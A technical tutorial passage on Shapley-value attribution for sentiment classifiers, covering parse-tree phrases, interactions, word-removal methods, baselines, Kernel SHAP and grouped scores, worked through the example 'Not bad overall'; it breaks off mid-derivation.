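# Explaining sentiment classifiers with Shapley-style scores over phrases and parse trees

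## Sentiment classifiers, parse trees and Shapley values

Sentiment analysis means judging from a text whether its writer thinks well or badly of something, such as a film, a restaurant or a company's earnings. A sentiment classifier is a program that does this. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on examples, and nobody can tell from a network's millions of internal numbers why it judged a particular review to be negative. Researchers therefore explain the output afterwards, most commonly by giving each part of the text an attribution score, which measures how much that part moved the output and in which direction.

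Most attribution methods score words one at a time. In their review of the field, *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022) argue that this is an oversimplification for text, because words interact strongly and a word's contribution depends on its neighbours. The methods described here also score phrases, which are taken from the sentence's grammar and range from single words to the whole sentence. The scores come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it.

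A classifier usually outputs a set of probabilities. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) use FinBERT, a language model for financial text, which outputs the probabilities that a text is positive, neutral and negative. They subtract the negative probability from the positive one to get a single score between −1 and 1. The output is simpler when there are only two classes. In one example from *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022), a small network, DistilBERT, labels a film review as negative with 79.5% confidence. An attribution explains the number rather than the label. Removing a word can change the number without changing the label, so the number gives more information about each word's effect.

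The example below uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier assigns to "positive". Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, +3 to about 95%, and −3 to about 5%.

### Parse trees and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

Some groups of words act as units in a sentence, and linguists call these units constituents. In "the old waiter smiled", the first three words form a constituent, since "he" can replace them. "Old waiter smiled" is not a constituent, although its words are next to each other. Constituents nest inside one another, and a parse tree records the nesting, with the whole sentence at the top and single words at the bottom. A program called a parser produces the tree.

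The running example in what follows is the three-word review "Not bad overall". Its tree, in brackets, is ((not bad) overall):

```
        not bad overall
          /         \
      not bad     overall
      /     \
    not     bad
```

The tree has five nodes: one for each of the three words, one for "not bad" and one for the whole review. "Bad overall" has no node because "not" attaches to "bad" before "overall" does.

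Some natural-sounding strings are not constituents. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) open their chapter *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* with six titles that are not, among them *Love Actually* and *A Scanner Darkly*, which the linguist Geoffrey Pullum collected because such titles are so rare. They also quote Groucho Marx's line "One morning I shot an elephant in my pajamas," in which either the speaker or the elephant may be wearing the pajamas. Each reading has its own parse tree. A parser has to pick one, and any explanation that relies on the tree depends on that choice.

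*Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the standard source of sentences with parse trees and sentiment ratings. The researchers began with 10,662 snippets from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative. The Stanford Parser split some snippets into separate sentences, giving 11,855 in total, and produced a tree for each. The trees contain 215,154 distinct phrases, from single words to full sentences. Three human judges rated each phrase on a slider with 25 positions that started at neutral. They saw the phrases in random order and out of context, so that the text following a phrase in its review could not affect its rating. The judges mostly chose a few marked positions, so the researchers reduced the scale to five classes, from very negative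 to very positive.

Most of the short phrases were neutral, and strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones. Negating a positive sentence makes it negative, but negating a negative sentence may only make it less negative. For example, a film that is "not terrible" need not be good. The neural network that Socher and colleagues trained on the ratings learned some of this. It predicted neutral for the sentence "It's definitely not dull", although it scored both "not" and "dull" as negative by themselves. On 21 positive sentences and their negations, it reversed the sentiment correctly in 71.4% of cases, against 19.0% for a simpler classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. The test is small, but the wide gap suggests that classifiers differ considerably in how they combine words.

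The treebank has human ratings for exactly the nodes that these methods score, so attribution scores can be compared with the ratings. Agreement does not show that a score is faithful, meaning that it describes what the classifier computes, because a classifier can reach the right label for "not bad" in a way that no human judge would recognise.

### Players, coalitions and the Shapley value

Suppose several people run a business together and want to divide the profit according to what each contributed. Game theorists call the people players and any group of them a coalition. If the players know what every coalition would have earned on its own, they can work out what difference each player makes.

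For a text, the players are its words, and a coalition is a set of words that are kept while the rest are removed. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S remain, minus its output when all words are removed, so the empty coalition has a value of zero. The method of removing a word is a separate choice, with options such as deleting it or replacing it with a placeholder.

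Chen and Jordan (2019) point out in *LS-Tree* that each node of a parse tree corresponds to a set of words, so a tree is a collection of coalitions. "Not bad overall" has seven non-empty coalitions, five of which are nodes on its parse tree. The other two, "not overall" and "bad overall", are not grammatical units, but the game-theoretic calculation needs their values too.

The values in the table are inventions, small whole numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. They are in log-odds of "positive".

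| Words that stay | v |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −3 |
| overall | 0 |
| not bad | +2 |
| not overall | −1 |
| bad overall | −3 |
| not bad overall | +3 |

On their own, this imaginary classifier scores "bad" as strongly negative, "not" as mildly negative and "overall" as neutral. It scores "not bad" as positive, though the treebank's judges tended to rate negated negatives lower. Adding "overall" makes the score slightly more positive.

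How much of the final +3 should each word receive? The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed an answer in the early 1950s. Let the players arrive one at a time, and credit each with the change in value at the moment of arrival. The credit depends on who is already there, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. This average is the Shapley value. With n players in a set N, the formula for player i is

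φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the change that i makes on joining S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can arrive in |S|! different orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)!.

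Three words can be added in six orders, but they always keep their original positions relative to each other in the text. If the order is "bad", "overall", "not", the classifier is given "bad", then "bad overall", then "not bad overall". The value goes from 0 to −3, stays at −3, then rises to +3, so "bad" receives −3, "overall" 0 and "not" +6. The other five orders work in the same way.

| Order of arrival | not | bad | overall |
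|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, overall | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| not, overall, bad | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| bad, not, overall | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| bad, overall, not | +6 | −3 | 0 |
| overall, not, bad | −1 | +4 | 0 |
| overall, bad, not | +6 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The main argument for this way of averaging is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, at once.

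- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the whole text. Here 2.33, 0.33 and 0.33 make 3, apart from rounding.
- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference to every coalition receive the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the output receives zero.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two other outputs, a word's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* gives Shapley's own 1953 list of three axioms, the first of which covers both efficiency and dummy.

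An example from Chen and Guo illustrates efficiency. FinBERT scores a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter at 0.94, and their neutral comparison sentence at −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". These add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores.

Symmetry is easier to misread. It requires words that behave alike to get equal scores, but words can also get equal scores without behaving alike. In the running example, "bad" and "overall" both score 0.33, although "bad" has a value of −3 alone and "overall" has a value of 0.

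How much the axioms prove is in dispute. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) points out that the axioms govern only how coalition values are turned into scores, not where those values come from, and that no method of averaging can repair a badly chosen value function. Of the four axioms, the paper regards efficiency as the one that matters for explaining a model, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. Other averages over coalitions are possible, such as the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally. This seems right as far as it goes. The uniqueness theorem shows that the division followed certain rules, but not whether the classifier's output with certain words missing was a sensible quantity to divide.

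The amount of computation is a more practical limit. A text with d words has 2^d coalitions, so a sentence of 20 words, about the average length in the treebank, has more than a million. In practice people estimate the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. The best-known tool for this is Kernel SHAP, part of the SHAP framework, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Using longer pieces of text as players also reduces the number of coalitions. *FinLLM-KG* (2026), which describes a system that scores financial news for trading, uses Kernel SHAP with whole sentences as the players. It also treats four facts from a company's annual report as players, and since these form only 16 coalitions, it can calculate their Shapley values exactly.

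### The puzzle of "bad", and interaction

In the running example, "bad" scores −3 on its own, the most negative score of any word in the review, but its Shapley value is +0.33, the same as that of the neutral word "overall".

The arithmetic is correct. "Bad" lowers the output by 3 in the three orders where it comes before "not". In the other three it raises the output by 3 or 4, because "not" by itself is mildly negative and "not bad" is praise. These large, opposite effects average to +0.33, so a reader who sees only that score would naturally conclude that "bad" hardly mattered.

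Simpler methods have the same problem. One common approach removes a single word from the full text and records the change. Removing "bad" from "Not bad overall" moves the value from +3 to −1, so "bad" would score +4. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the opposite example, "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the text less negative, so "interesting" gets a negative score.

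Chen and Guo's guarantee about the signs of Shapley values does not rule this out. They prove that if a word never lowers the output, whatever the other words are, its score cannot be negative, and if it never raises the output, its score cannot be positive. Negation falls outside this guarantee because a word like "bad" can raise or lower the output, depending on whether "not" is present.

The scores also don't show that a reversal took place. A second classifier could simply add fixed amounts of 2.33 for "not", 0.33 for "bad" and 0.33 for "overall". It would treat "bad" as slightly positive in every context and take no account of negation. Its Shapley values for "Not bad overall" would also be 2.33, 0.33 and 0.33, so two classifiers that work in completely different ways would have the same explanation. Some loss is unavoidable when three scores summarize seven coalition values, but here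 they omit the reversal, which is what a reader would most want to know about.

The missing part has a name. The interaction of two words is the value of the pair minus the values of the two words separately. For "not" and "bad" it is

v(not bad) − v(not) − v(bad) = 2 − (−1) − (−3) = 6.

If the classifier only added up the values of its words, "not bad" would have a value of −4. Its actual value is +2, so the interaction is 6. Jin and colleagues likewise define the surplus from combining two phrases as the importance of the combination minus the importance of its parts. Chen and Jordan describe interaction as a deviation from linearity, so every interaction is zero in a classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word.

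The interaction for a larger group is the group's value minus everything that its smaller subgroups already account for. In "Not bad overall", the other two pairs have no interaction, because "not overall" has the same value as "not", and "bad overall" has the same value as "bad". The interaction for all three words is therefore 3 − (−1) − (−3) − 0 − 6 = 1, which is the extra emphasis that "overall" adds to "not bad".

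These quantities, which game theorists call Harsanyi dividends, explain where the odd score came from. Il Idrissi and colleagues recall a theorem by which the Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the players involved. So "bad" keeps its own −3, receives half of the 6 that it shares with "not", and takes a third of the final 1:

−3 + 6/2 + 1/3 = 0.33.

"Not" receives −1 + 3 + 1/3 = 2.33 by the same rule. The reversal is an interaction that belongs to the pair, and the rule splits it equally between the two words by convention. The values therefore don't show that "not" did the reversing and "bad" was reversed, though a person would probably describe it that way.

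In Chen and Guo's experiments with real models, changing "strong" earnings to "stable" earnings raises the Shapley value of "earnings" from 0.05 to 0.34. They attribute this to an interaction, because "stable" is vague until one knows what is stable. In another of their examples, which sorts companies into industries, the interaction can be calculated from the figures they give. A language model assigns "The company is a leading marketplace" to finance with a probability of 0.16. Adding "lending" raises this to 0.82, adding "AI" lowers it to 0.03, and adding both gives 0.33. Relative to the original sentence, "lending" adds 0.66, "AI" subtracts 0.13 and the two together add 0.17, so their interaction is 0.17 − 0.66 + 0.13 = −0.36. The Shapley values are 0.48 for "lending" and −0.31 for "AI". More than half of the negative score for "AI" is its share of the interaction, so the score overstates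 how much "AI" alone lowers the probability of finance.

The natural place to show an interaction between neighbouring parts of a parse tree is the node where they join. The words in "not bad" have values of −1 and −3, but the node for the phrase has a value of +2, so the change of sign is easy to see. One level up, where "overall" joins the phrase, the value rises to +3.

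## Choosing the output to explain and the way words are removed

The coalition values depend on which number is treated as the classifier's output and what the classifier is given in place of an absent word. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies attribution methods by these two choices and by the rule that turns the resulting outputs into scores. Two of the methods it covers, IME and Kernel SHAP, explain the same kind of output and compute Shapley values, but IME draws replacement values uniformly from all possible values, while Kernel SHAP draws them from real data. Two people can therefore correctly report different Shapley values for the same prediction.

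### Probability, log-odds or a margin

Suppose that a text has log-odds of 0 without two particular words, and that each word adds 2 whether or not the other is there. The log-odds are then 0 with neither word, 2 with one and 4 with both, which correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. The first word to arrive adds 0.38 to the probability and the second adds only 0.10. The interaction in probabilities is

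0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28,

although in log-odds it is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. This classifier does nothing but add. The interaction comes from the conversion to probabilities, because the curve flattens as it approaches 0 or 1, an effect known as saturation.

Someone who acts on the probability may want to know that the second word hardly changed it. Log-odds are better for finding out how the classifier combines words, because words whose effects simply add up on that scale show no interaction. But log-odds exaggerate differences near certainty. Raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.998 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, more than raising it from 0.50 to 0.88, though few decisions would depend on the change from 0.98 to 0.998.

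The scale also matters in "Not bad overall", where the Shapley values in log-odds were 2.33 for "not" and 0.33 each for "bad" and "overall". If the empty text has a probability of 0.50, the same calculation on probabilities gives 0.33 for "not", 0.10 for "bad" and 0.02 for "overall", so "bad" and "overall" are no longer tied even though the classifier is the same.

*Beyond Additivity* (2025) proposes learning the scale instead of choosing it, by fitting an increasing transformation that makes the coalition values as close to additive as possible. This can remove interactions caused by saturation but not those caused by negation, because on any increasing scale "not" and "bad" each lower the output while "not bad" raises it. An interaction that remains under every increasing transformation is better evidence about the classifier than one that appears only in probabilities.

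Even the sign of a score can depend on the scale. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied a simple model that adds two independent features to get its log-odds. They treated an absent feature as unknown and averaged over its possible values. A feature's log-odds score depends only on its own value and average, but its probability score also depends on the other feature and on how widely both vary. When both features are exactly average and the model leans towards "yes", the log-odds scores are zero and the probability scores are positive. This is again due to saturation. Learning a feature's value narrows the range of possible log-odds, and where the curve that converts log-odds to probability flattens, a narrower range has a higher average probability. Kumar and Chandran also computed scores for the bare yes-or-no decision. These scores jump at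 the threshold, so two nearly identical inputs on either side can have very different explanations.

With three classes, one can also explain the margin between two of them, such as the positive minus the negative probability, which Chen and Guo use. By additivity, a word's score for the margin equals its score for "positive" minus its score for "negative", so one can examine the two parts separately. A margin of 0 may come from a text that is certainly neutral or from one where the classifier gives equal probability to praise and criticism. A margin between probabilities also saturates, and with only two classes it is just 2p − 1, which doubles every probability score without adding information.

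### Six ways to remove a word

A classifier needs some text as input, so an explanation method must define what text the classifier receives when a word is removed. The table shows possible ways to remove "bad" from "Not bad overall", using made-up replacement words.

| Removal method | Input when "bad" is absent | Question behind the score | Cost per coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | not overall | What if the text lacked this word? | One run of the classifier |
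| Padding | not, a blank filler, overall | What if this position were empty? | One run |
| Mask token | not, a symbol for a hidden word, overall | What if the word were unknown? | One run |
| Background data | "not Tuesday overall" and other samples | What if a word from some other text stood here? | One run per sample |
| Language model | "not great overall" and other samples | What if another likely word stood here? | One run per sample, plus the language model |
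| Neutral wording | not average overall | How does this text differ from one chosen alternative? | One run, plus the work of choosing |

Deleting words takes little computation and often leaves readable text, but the remaining pieces can combine to mean something new. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains language models that classify table rows written out as text, gives the example of "Age: 50". Deleting the "5" leaves "Age: 0", and the model's output may then reflect an impossible age. TabSHAP therefore keeps or removes the whole entry.

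Padding puts a filler token in place of a removed word so that the other words keep their positions. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) give an example of how this can go wrong in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. A classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive, and replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890. That is a drop of about 1.75 in log-odds, so the comma gets nearly as much credit as each of the two positive words in the earlier example. Since a comma doesn't indicate whether a film is fun, the drop probably happened because padding in the middle of a sentence disrupted the classifier.

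Some language models are first trained to fill in a symbol called a mask token. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for the software package shapiq, replaces removed words with this token in a DistilBERT model trained on film reviews. The tutorial sets the output for the fully masked text to zero. "I really loved this amazing film" then has a value of 0.472, of which "amazing" receives 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137. "This movie was terrible and boring" has a value of −1.521. Both reviews have six words, so both values are measured from the output for six masks. Although both reviews are emphatic, the positive one is much closer to that output, which suggests that the classifier rates six masks as fairly positive. If so, the words of praise have small scores partly because the output had little room to rise, and setting the starting point to zero conceals this.

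*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) avoids masks for models that generate text one token at a time, because masking gives degenerate outputs there. It compares deleting words with filling the gaps from other texts in the dataset. In its example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest gives 0.72. Filling the gaps instead produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. The two adjectives preserve 79% of the difference from the empty text under deletion and 39% when the gaps are filled. Neither input is normal English, so it is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth.

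### Replacement words from data or from a language model

Replacing removed words with words drawn from background data avoids special symbols, and averaging over many draws reduces the influence of any one replacement. But the replacements come from other texts and often make no sense in their new surroundings. GrammarSHAP switched from background data to masks.

The choice of scale also matters when averaging over replacements. Suppose half of the replacements give log-odds of 0 and half give 4. The average is 2, but averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result to log-odds gives only 1.05, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. A description of any method that samples replacements is therefore incomplete unless it says whether the averaging happens before or after the conversion to log-odds.

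A language model can supply words that fit the context. Kim and colleagues use BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words, to estimate how likely each word is in the gap. They run the classifier on the candidates, average the resulting probabilities weighted by how likely each candidate is, and take the log-odds of that average. In their tests on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, words that human judges had rated neutral received an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 with padding. BERT has 30,522 candidates for every gap. Ignoring the very unlikely ones reduces the average to 791 with almost no effect on the scores, but two gaps with 791 candidates each still give more than 600,000 combinations, and most coalitions leave more than two gaps.

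The scores now also depend on a second model. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, without changing the classifier, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. The extra training had presumably made BERT more likely to predict such words in a film review.

Likely replacement words may also carry sentiment of their own. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) examines the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier labels negative. Scoring "plot" when "confusing" is absent means comparing a text that contains "plot" with one that contains a substitute. In one comparison, the classifier gives "plot is fun but brief" a 0.0347 probability of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a probability of 0.5147. "Plot" therefore appears to make the review much less negative, but the difference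 depends as much on "practice" as on "plot".

Lu proposes that a replacement should be uninformative, meaning that the classifier's probabilities given only the replacement should be the same as with no information about the text. This is a sensible first check but, as Lu acknowledges, not a sufficient one, because a word can be neutral alone and still change the output in combination with others.

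### Why classifiers behave oddly on incomplete texts

Training adjusts a network until its outputs fit the training texts. It does not directly constrain the outputs for very different texts, which researchers call out-of-distribution, such as a sentence in which eight words out of ten are masks. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Each word's score compares the classifier's output for that word with its output for a lone mask. The classifier never saw a lone mask in training, so its output for the mask depends largely on its random starting weights and on technical settings, and that output affects every word's score.

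Hase and colleagues accept that the score is still a fact about this classifier, because replacing the word did change the output by that amount. They object that people take such a score to show what the classifier learned to treat as evidence, which cannot be inferred from a number that could change with the random starting weights. The classifier's odd reaction to damaged text is useful for predicting how it will handle such text, but it is noise in an explanation of why it called a review negative.

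To find which removal methods reduce classifiers' accuracy least, researchers trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks, one of them sentiment classification. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with mask tokens or blocked the model from attending to the removed positions. With BERT on sentiment, replacing a word's internal representation with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than masking. With RoBERTa, deleting words was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention.

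Averaging over language-model words was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues. But the two experiments differ in how much text is missing. Kim and colleagues score one word at a time, and they stop their test at 20% of the words because BERT's guesses get worse as more words are missing. Computing Shapley values requires many texts with more missing words than that. Words are added in random order, and each word is equally likely to take any position, so about half of the comparisons use texts with less than half of their words. The results of Hase and colleagues are therefore more relevant here, though accuracy is a rough measure of how odd a text is, because a replacement word with its own sentiment can change the label of a normal sentence.

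### Training on masked inputs

The more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts too. For each text in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with the same label but most of its words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Accuracy on incomplete texts rose by as much as 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared.

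Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained classifiers with half of each batch intact and a random share of each remaining text masked, from none to all of it. On 16 datasets, they found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took up to about twice as long. The clearest difference was on fully masked texts. These contain no information except their length, so a classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Classifiers with ordinary training did worse than that, while those trained with masking matched it.

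After such training, the value function's zero point has a meaning. The output for an empty text roughly reflects how common each class is, and the scores describe how the words move the output away from that baseline. Without such training, the scores start from an arbitrary number. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole language model, Steerling-8B, which is trained from the beginning to restore masked text. This approach only works for those who can train the model. An auditor with access only to a finished classifier has to choose among imperfect removal methods, and retraining would produce a different classifier to explain.

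### Baseline Shapley values and the FinBERT example

Replacing removed words with a chosen neutral wording requires neither special symbols nor sampling. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi introduced this method, baseline Shapley, in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). The user picks a complete alternative input, called the baseline, and every absent part takes the baseline's value. If the baseline consists of real words, the method compares two texts that somebody might have written. The baseline can also be a row of symbols, as in *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which uses mask tokens for one task and spaces for another.

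The FinBERT scores used earlier to illustrate efficiency are baseline Shapley values. Chen and Guo compare "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" (0.94) with the baseline "The company reported financial statement for this year" (−0.04).

| Phrase in the sentence | Wording in the baseline | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| strong | nothing | 0.95 |
| earnings | financial statement | 0.05 |
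| for this quarter | for this year | −0.02 |

Three phrases with two possible wordings each make eight texts. If only "strong" is kept, FinBERT's input is "The company reported strong financial statement for this year". The score for "strong" is a weighted average of the effect of inserting it into the four texts that lack it. The text where both other phrases have the baseline's wording and the one where both have the original wording get a weight of one third each, and the two mixed texts get one sixth each. "The company reported" is the same in both sentences, so it receives nothing.

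Each score depends on the alternative used for comparison. The 0.05 for "earnings" means that FinBERT's output hardly changes when "earnings" replaces "financial statement". The −0.02 measures the effect of naming a quarter rather than a year, so it doesn't show whether mentioning a period matters at all. "Strong" has no counterpart in the baseline, so its 0.95 instead measures the effect of adding the word, as deletion would.

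A different baseline would change the scores. In Chen and Guo's example, the sentence scores 0.87 when "stable" replaces "strong". If that version were the baseline, "strong" would be the only word that differed, so it would receive the whole difference, 0.94 − 0.87 = 0.07, and "earnings" would receive 0. The score for "strong" would fall from 0.95 to 0.07 even though the sentence and the classifier stayed the same. A baseline with "weak" would presumably raise it above 0.95.

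Sudjianto and Burakov report a similar shift in a simulation of credit scoring. They explained the score of an applicant who had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of the available credit. The missed payment contributed most to the poor score when the applicant was compared with a broad group of applicants who narrowly passed, but heavy use of credit contributed most when the comparison was with passing applicants whose payment histories were more like the applicant's.

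No baseline is therefore correct for every purpose. Lu's criterion favours wording that gives the classifier no information, which suits explaining why a text is positive at all. Sundararajan and Najmi treat the baseline as a way to express the context of the explanation, and note that choosing and interpreting it is extra work for the user. An investor who expected "stable" earnings has good reason to prefer the 0.07.

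### What to report with the scores

The simplest safeguard is to print, beside the scores, the full text and the text with everything removed, each with its output before any shift to zero. The report should name the scale and specify what replaces an absent word. If replacements are sampled, it should give their source, their number and whether the outputs were averaged before or after conversion to log-odds. It should also state whether the classifier was trained on incomplete texts.

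If there is time for one more calculation, it should repeat the scoring with a second removal method. Basu and Chakraborty recommend showing both results and treating any difference between them as uncertainty in the method. The explanation should not depend on a word whose score changes sign between the two. For the FinBERT example, this caption would be enough: "Positive minus negative probability, from −0.04 for the baseline sentence to 0.94 for the full sentence; absent phrases take the baseline's wording, and 'strong' is deleted."

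## Scoring phrases one tree level at a time

Once the output and the removal method are settled, the next choice is which words to remove together. GrammarSHAP, which Mosca and colleagues published in 2022, takes these units from the parse tree. It computes a Shapley value for each short phrase as a whole, then starts again with longer phrases, until each sentence is a single unit. For "Not bad overall" the scores are:

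| Level | Players | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not; bad; overall | 2.33; 0.33; 0.33 |
| 1 | not bad; overall | 2.50; 0.50 |
| 2 | not bad overall | 3.00 |

The scores at each level add up to +3, apart from rounding. But each level is calculated separately, so a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its parts' scores. For example, "not bad" has a grouped Shapley value of 2.50, although the unrounded scores of its two words add up to 2.67.

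### From a review to a set of players

The procedure first parses the complete text once with the Berkeley Neural Parser, described in *Constituency Parsing with a Self-Attentive Encoder* (Kitaev and Klein, 2018). A neural network scores every stretch of adjacent words for each grammatical label it might carry, such as "noun phrase". A tree's score is the sum of its constituents' scores, and a search algorithm finds the highest-scoring tree. Training adjusts the network so that the correct tree outscores every other tree by a margin that grows with the number of wrong constituents in the other tree. In "not bad overall", the phrases "not bad" and "bad overall" overlap, so a tree can contain at most one of them.

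The next step is to align the parser's words with the classifier's tokens. The parser works with whole words, but DistilBERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces called subword tokens. All the pieces of a word must belong to the same player. Contractions are harder to align. The software that usually prepares text for the parser, spaCy, splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", while DistilBERT's tokenizer splits it into "don", an apostrophe and "t". Because these splits fall in different places, the safest solution is to make "don't" one player, although the negation then has no score of its own.

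The procedure then cuts the tree. Mosca and colleagues number the levels from the bottom, with single words at level 0 and complete sentences at the top. Because branches differ in length, a cut also needs a rule for those that end early. The paper does not specify one, but a simple rule is to take, at level h, the largest phrases with at most h layers of grouping inside them. "Not bad" has one layer and "overall" has none, so they are the two players at level 1. In a longer review, a single word and a ten-word clause can be players at the same level.

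Each phrase is now a list of token positions that GrammarSHAP masks or keeps together. It estimates the phrases' scores with Kernel SHAP, then moves up one level of the tree and repeats the calculation.

The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes two other methods that use the parser differently, both for explaining text generators. MExGen uses spaCy to divide the input into words, phrases or sentences before it computes scores. SyntaxShap still scores single words, but it uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, to select the coalitions that enter the calculation.

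### The regression behind the scores

Kernel SHAP finds Shapley values by fitting a simple additive model to the classifier. The model gives each player one number, φ(i), and predicts the value of a coalition by adding up its members' numbers. The fit minimises

Σ π(S) × [ v(S) − Σ φ(i) ]²

where the outer sum runs over coalitions S and the inner one over the players in S. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that the solution is exactly the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

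π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ].

Here M is the number of players, s is the number of players in S, and C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The intuition behind the equivalence is that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and an average is the solution to a least-squares problem. The equivalence is older than Kernel SHAP. The software paper *shapr* (2025) also credits Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau, who published it in 1988.

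The formula divides by zero for the empty text and the full text, so their weights are infinite. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that these weights become constraints requiring the model to predict both values exactly, so the scores always add up to the value of the full text. Some software gets almost the same result by using a very large weight, such as a million.

At level 1 of "Not bad overall" there are two players, and the two coalitions that contain one player each have a weight of 1/2. Let a be the score of "not bad" and b the score of "overall". The regression minimises

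½ (2 − a)² + ½ (0 − b)², with a + b = 3.

The solution is a = 2.5 and b = 0.5, so the fitted model predicts 2.5 for "not bad" alone and 0.5 for "overall" alone. The actual values are 2 and 0, so both predictions are 0.5 too high. The fit is much worse at the word level. The model predicts +0.33 for "bad" alone, against an actual value of −3, and it is off by more than 3 for four of the six coalitions other than the empty and full text. Additive scores describe this classifier fairly well if the units are "not bad" and "overall", but badly if they are the three separate words. Explanations normally omit these errors, although readers could use them to judge how much the scores leave out.

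Longer texts have too many coalitions to evaluate them all, so *shapr* samples coalitions with probability proportional to their weights, and always includes the empty and full texts. The weights are highest for very small and very large coalitions. In a sentence with 20 words as players, a coalition of one word or of 19 has a weight of 0.05, while a coalition of ten has a weight of about one millionth. Although there are far more coalitions of ten, about 15% of the draws keep a single word and remove the other 19. If the classifier has not trained on masked texts, its outputs for those inputs are among the least reliable.

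Grouping helps with both problems. The same sentence divided into four phrases has only 16 coalitions, so the scores need no sampling, and the smallest non-empty coalition contains a whole phrase. A review with 200 words in ten sentences has 1,024 coalitions at the sentence level, which is also manageable. Sampling error mainly affects the lower levels, where there are the most players. Mosca and colleagues do not report how many coalitions they sampled, so we don't know how large this error is in their explanations.

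### Grouped scores and summed scores

When phrases are the players, the Shapley formula stays the same, except that n is the number of phrases. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) traces grouped Shapley values to a 1989 paper by the economist Faruk Gul and shows that they are the only values that satisfy linearity, dummy, symmetry and efficiency for a given set of groups. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend grouped values for models with many inputs. Putting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula's sum by a factor of more than 10^13.

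The alternative is to add up word scores. *TokenShapley* (2025), a method that traces a language model's answer back to its source text, scores a source sentence in this way. It also adds up scores over the words of the answer. The additivity axiom justifies that second sum because the answer's words are separate outputs, but it does not cover adding up the scores of several players, which here are the words of the source sentence. The sentence's total is usable, but in general it is not the Shapley value of the sentence.

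To see where the two scores differ, let d(T) be what a combination of words T adds beyond its smaller parts. These are the Harsanyi dividends calculated earlier: −1 for "not", −3 for "bad", 6 for "not" and "bad" together, 1 for all three words, and 0 for every other combination. A coalition's value is the sum of d(T) over all the combinations it contains.

The word-level Shapley value divides d(T) equally among the |T| words of T, because each is equally likely to be added last and complete the combination. If t of those words belong to phrase P, the summed score of P includes t/|T| of d(T).

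When whole phrases arrive, d(T) enters with the last phrase that contains a word of T. If T touches k phrases, each is equally likely to be that last one, and each receives d(T)/k. Subtracting the summed score from the grouped score gives

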